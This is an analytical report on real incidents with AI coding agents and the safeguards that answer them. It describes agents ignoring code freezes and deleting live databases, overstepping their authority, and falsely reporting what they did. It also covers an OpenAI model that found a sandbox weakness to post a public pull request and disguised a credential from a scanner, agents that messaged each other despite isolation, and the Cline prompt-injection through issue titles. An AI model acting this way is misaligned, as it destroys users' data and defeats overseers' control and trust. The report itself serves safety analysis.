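The AI tool could cause trouble without any permissions of its own because a person acted on its advice. One missing check was to compare that advice with a current source. Amazon also concedes that its systems let the engineering team's mistake affect more than it should have. Outdated instruction files similarly misled agents in Xu and Wu's tests, but here a person, rather than an agent, applied the outdated information to the live system.

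Accounts of the other incidents differ. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of an internal document, the first of which listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months. Someone deleted that reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon maintains that none of the incidents involved AI-written code. Both accounts could be accurate, since a person might have written an "assisted" change after asking an AI tool for advice.

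Amazon updated its internal guidance. CNBC reported that an executive had also promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop, but Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI.

### Delegated agents: failures without an attacker

When an agent can run commands, its mistakes can take effect without a person acting on them. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) searched 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 AI models and coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures during ordinary work. They rated 326 of these high or critical in severity, and 170 involved data loss. More than 65 per cent arose while an agent was fixing a bug or setting up and configuring a system.

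The main kinds of failure were ignored constraints, destructive operations, actions beyond the agent's authority and misleading reports. Several could occur in one session. For example, one developer told Claude to add new code without changing any existing code. Claude changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. Claude then falsely reported that it had undone the change.

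### The Replit database deletion

The best-known destructive case happened in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change, and that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

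SaaStr gives the customer's side. The application used the same database for development and for live data, and the agent could change it. Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters not to make changes, but the platform had no way to enforce a freeze, so the only barrier was text in the prompt. Jarmak argues more generally that the damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach, and a warning in the prompt does not reduce that access.

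The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it himself. SaaStr describes the false answer as deception, but also notes that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, which is a simpler explanation. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can generate a plausible explanation of its behavior whether or not the explanation is accurate.

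Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of development and live databases, better recovery tools and a mode in which the agent could only plan. He also offered Lemkin a refund and promised a post-mortem, according to NDTV. According to Replit's current documentation, the editor and the published application use separate databases, so development changes do not directly alter live data. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that a planning mode could enforce a freeze.

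### Kiro and the AWS outage

Amazon's other disputed case involves its cloud business, AWS, and its coding agent, Kiro. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Kiro change a system that customers used, and the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", according to a Financial Times report summarised by The Standard. The service interruption lasted 13 hours.

Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, normally needs two people to approve its changes. But Hart (2026) writes in *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* that it had its operator's permissions, which a human error had made broader than expected. That access let it act without the two approvals.

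Amazon blames the outage on user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or a manual action. It describes the damage as small, with one service for tracking cloud costs down in one of 39 regions, and says no customer contacted the company about it. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reports that Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

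Much of this dispute is about which cause to name. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, and according to the newspaper, the agent decided to use that access. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but neither side's account establishes whether one would have.

Several Amazon employees told the Financial Times about a second incident, involving the coding assistant Amazon Q Developer, according to The Decoder. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false", and the public record does not settle whether one did. Amazon's remedies for the December outage included mandatory peer review for access to live systems, which would help whichever cause of the outage one emphasises.

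### A result posted to the wrong place

In the Replit and Kiro cases, the agent used access it already had. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an agent that got around a restriction. The company was testing an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub.

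The model followed the contest's instructions. A sandbox was supposed to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened a public pull request. OpenAI closed the pull request quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it.

The sandbox was one weak point. The other was that many controls judge each action separately, so each step could look acceptable even though the whole sequence broke a rule. In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that a scanner would not recognise it, and wrote in its comments that this was the purpose.

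OpenAI paused internal use of the model, trained it to keep track of instructions over long sessions and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small set of earlier failures. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. But it gives no percentages, and a test based on known failures is easier than one based on new failures. OpenAI restored limited access and says it saw no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. No outside account of these events is available.

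### Ticket triggers: the Cline case

Lemkin and OpenAI's staff at least started the agents that ignored their instructions. With an automatic trigger, the instructions may come from a stranger.

Cline, an open-source coding tool, added an agent to its GitHub repository on 21 December 2025 to sort incoming issues. *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account, explains that any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and that it could run commands on its host machine. The issue's title became part of the agent's prompt, so someone could hide a prompt injection in the title and make the agent run commands of their choice.

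The agent could read the code and write to issues on GitHub, but it could not change the code or publish a release. The missing check was between the sorting job and the job that published Cline's nightly releases. Willison (2026) explains in the note *Clinejection* that the two jobs shared a store of temporary files and that the release job held the publishing credentials, so tampering with the sorting job could affect the release job.

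Adnan Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, first told Cline about it on 1 January 2026. He tried again through several channels but got no useful reply, and on 9 February he published his findings in a report also titled *Clinejection*. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials. The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have credentials that still worked, and he passed the warning on to Cline. Cline replied that it had revoked all the old credentials, but it had deleted the wrong one for npm, the registry from which developers install JavaScript packages.

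On 17 February, someone used the credential that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It remained the current version for about eight hours. Anyone who installed it also got OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program they had not asked for.

### Two accounts of cause and harm

Khan and Cline agree about the design flaw. In Khan's tests on a copy of the repository, the agent followed the planted instruction every time. Khan and Cline also agree that Cline responded too slowly and failed to revoke the credential.

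It is less certain how the intruder got that credential. Khan found odd failures in the nightly release job between 31 January and 3 February, which suggested someone had already tampered with the stored files. He considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in but could not confirm that the intruder had used it. Rizwan presents the unauthorised release as a consequence of the same flaw. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*, an outside analysis, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed the exact method of theft. The case is strong evidence that the design was unsafe, and slightly weaker evidence that a prompt injection caused this release.

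Their descriptions of the harm differ because they cover what happened, what could have happened, or both. Rizwan calls the actual impact low, reporting that the release contained no malicious code, that nobody gained access to user data, and that Cline's more widely used editor extensions were unaffected. Khan, writing before the release, described what could happen if an attacker published a malicious update to a tool with millions of installations. SafeDep accepts that the added program was harmless but points out that the same method could have delivered software that steals passwords.

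Cline had told Khan that its normal release process required a maintainer's approval, but on 17 February anyone with the credential could bypass that process by publishing directly to npm. Cline has since stopped using long-lived npm credentials and now ties each release to a specific automated run. It also keeps shared temporary files out of its release jobs. Its staff test that an old credential no longer works instead of trusting a dashboard. Any future agent that sorts issues will have read-only access and no command line.

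Cline's agent started work from tickets, as a ticket-triggered team does, but it worked alone and did not write code. A team that fixes bugs needs more access than Cline now plans to allow. A private issue tracker reduces the risk but does not remove it, because a support worker who pastes a customer's email into the invoice ticket also pastes any instruction hidden in the email.

### Agent teams: what could go wrong, and how much of it has

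None of these incidents involved a ticket-triggered agent team writing a company's software, but such teams are still rare, so this is weak evidence that they are safe. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test of hacking ability. METR reported the following month that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Although the test did not involve software development, the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and still found a way to exchange messages.

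The evidence for concern about teams of coding agents therefore comes mostly from single agents and laboratory tests. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analysed 1,794 runs by coding agents on 89 tasks. Most failures came from missing knowledge or false assumptions. They typically began early and often stayed hidden until the agent could no longer recover. In a team, other agents could build on the mistake during that time.

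How far an error spreads depends partly on how the agents share information. Jarmak contrasts pipelines, where an error contaminates the later steps, with shared systems that can keep an error local by recording the source and state of each piece of information. Suppose the first agent on the invoice ticket writes, "Tax is added before the discount." The agents that write and review the fix may treat this as the company's rule. If the first agent adds, "Inferred from the current code, not confirmed by accounts", the reviewing agent has a reason to look further. It could still approve the wrong total if it shares the first agent's blind spots, a risk Catalini and colleagues warn about.

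Al Hasan and Biswas describe a case of runaway spending by a single agent. A developer asked Claude Code to set up a small development environment on Microsoft's cloud. The agent chose a database that cost $375 a month, created duplicate services and gave no warning. Six months later, the developer received a $2,400 bill for an environment that should have cost about $30.

Automatic retries could multiply such costs. Suppose each attempt at a ticket runs for ten minutes, costs $3 and fails, and the orchestrator waits five minutes before trying again. Each ticket would then go through 96 attempts a day, costing $288. Ten such tickets would cost $5,760 over a weekend, and Symphony's default settings would let the retries continue after that.

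At Amazon, people argued over whether to blame Kiro or its operator. When a rule starts a team on the invoice ticket, there is no obvious operator. If the fix is wrong, the people who might be responsible include the support worker who filed the ticket, the developer who wrote the rule, the administrator who set the permissions and the person who approved the result. Jarmak's principle is to assign responsibility only where someone has control. That would excuse the support worker, who may not have known that the ticket would start anything, and a reviewer who had no power to stop the release.

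### Matching safeguards to risks

Each case suggests a safeguard, and these safeguards address different risks and slow the work in different ways. In the table, "least privilege" means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

| Safeguard | Risk it answers | Cost in speed | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted triggers | A stranger instructs the agent through a ticket | Someone has to look at outside tickets before a run starts | Would have stopped strangers from starting Cline's agent, but not an instruction that a trusted user pastes in |
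| Least privilege | The agent deletes or publishes something outside its task | Runs stop until someone grants the missing access | Would have protected Lemkin's live data; depends on enforcement, as OpenAI's sandbox showed |
| Separate credentials | One faulty or hijacked agent can reach live data or releases | More to set up, and an extra step between development and release | Would have kept Kiro from inheriting its operator's access, if the agent's own role was narrow |
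| Spending limits | Repeated failures or expensive services run up a bill | A limit can stop useful work before it is finished | Caps the loss by design, if it covers every account the agent can spend from |
| Human approval before release | A wrong change reaches customers | Finished work waits for a reviewer | Fails if the agent can go around it, or if the reviewer does not read the change |

These judgements come from working backwards through single cases, so they show that a safeguard would have blocked one route to the damage, not how often it prevents damage in general. For *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) collected 487 public records of agent-related events. They tried to record which controls were in place and whether those controls worked, but left the results out of their analysis because too few sources gave this information.

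The loss of speed is easier to estimate. Suppose outsiders file 40 tickets a day and a developer takes two minutes to decide whether an agent may start on each one. Restricting the trigger then takes 80 minutes of the developer's time a day, and every ticket that arrives overnight waits until morning. A company could reduce the time lost by letting agents start at once on tickets from its own staff, or by giving agents that handle outside tickets read-only access.

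Least privilege causes the most delay when a company first sets up its agents, because nobody knows exactly what access each task needs. If an agent that repairs invoices turns out to need a list of tax rates, its run stops until someone grants access. The delay should shrink as the team learns. Teams are tempted to avoid it by lending the agent a developer's account, which is how Kiro got its operator's permissions.

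Separate credentials limit the damage when another safeguard fails. Cline's sorting agent had narrow permissions on GitHub, but it could influence a job that held credentials for publishing a release. Khan also found that the credentials for Cline's nightly test versions could publish the main product. He recommended a separate identity for the test versions, so that a credential stolen from them would affect only the people who had chosen to try them. Someone would then have to maintain and replace a second set of accounts.

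A spending limit has to cover the account where the charges occur. In the Microsoft cloud case, the money went on services the agent had created, so a cap on the agent's own tokens would not have helped. The bill averaged $400 a month, so a $50 limit on the cloud account would have been reached after about four days if the charges built up evenly. For retries, the team could also cap the number of attempts per ticket. Three attempts at $3 each would limit the loss to $9 per ticket, but a temporary fault that outlasted them would leave good tickets unfinished.

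Human approval takes the most effort of the five for a team that produces many changes. It also depends on how carefully people review, and at the company He and colleagues studied, human review became less common as agents produced more code. Some designs, such as Symphony's, leave the decision about human approval to each team. A team can reduce the work by requiring approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as deleting data, publishing a release or changing what customers pay.

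The monitoring OpenAI added is a partial substitute. It interrupts a run only when something looks wrong, so most work continues without waiting. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions. Every false alarm brings back some of the delay the company hoped to avoid, but a monitor that rarely interrupts may miss more problems.

Whether a check is worth its cost depends on how often things go wrong. Suppose a five-minute approval costs $5 of a developer's time and catches half of all harmful releases, each of which would cost the company $10,000. The approval pays for itself if more than one release in 1,000 is harmful, so the company needs to know its failure rate to decide whether to require it.

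### Why incident reports give no failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all runs, including those without incidents. Suppose one agent has 50 known incidents and another has 10. If the first completed a million runs and the second 10,000, the second fails 20 times as often, even though it looks safer in a list of incidents. Kumar and colleagues state that their registry has no counts of total runs and cannot be used to estimate failure rates.

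Shares of incidents in the registry can also be misleading. In the records where an AI system of this kind acted by itself, 24 per cent involved real harm. The share was 8 per cent for assistants and 54 per cent for fully autonomous systems, but those two groups of records came from different kinds of source, so the gap doesn't prove that autonomy is dangerous.

Across the whole registry, 89 per cent of the records about attacks in the wild and accidental failures involved real harm, compared with under 2 per cent of those about flaws that researchers reported or demonstrated. Records about fully autonomous systems included many more attacks and accidents than records about tools that ask for approval, so the difference in harm between the two may reflect who reported what. The mechanisms in the cases above make it plausible that autonomy raises the risk, but these percentages cannot be used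 to estimate by how much.

The figures also depend on where the reports come from. When Kumar and colleagues removed the ten websites that supplied the most records, the 24 per cent rose to 40. Al Hasan and Biswas's 547 failures have a similar limitation. They are about 3 per cent of the GitHub issues searched, but an issue is a complaint or request that someone chose to file. The issues would not include millions of uneventful sessions, or failures that companies kept private.

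Individual records can also be wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, tracks AI incidents. Its entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which has a summary labelled as AI-generated, attributes permanent data loss to the Replit agent, although Lemkin recovered the data. Another OECD entry, *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), attributes outages in both the online store and AWS to AI-assisted code. Amazon denies that AI-written code was involved and says the store's incidents did not affect AWS. The two stories are easy to merge, but Amazon issued separate rebuttals for Kiro and the retail website, about three weeks apart, as Quinn (2026) notes in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*.

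Incident records are better suited to finding risks that tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents in which an attacker always triggers the failure. The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. One of the 92 is the Replit incident, in which an agent deleted a database during a code freeze.

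*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) examines 20,574 real sessions between developers and agents, so failure rates can be calculated from it, which isn't possible with a list of complaints. But rates from sessions where a developer was present would not apply directly to runs that start from tickets, because a developer can stop a mistake halfway.

A company that runs its own agents can count both runs and failures, but it needs many runs before a clean record means much. If 300 runs pass without a harmful action, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, at 95 per cent confidence. A company doing 20 runs a day would reach 300 in 15 days, and a rate of 1 in 100 would mean a harmful action about every five days.
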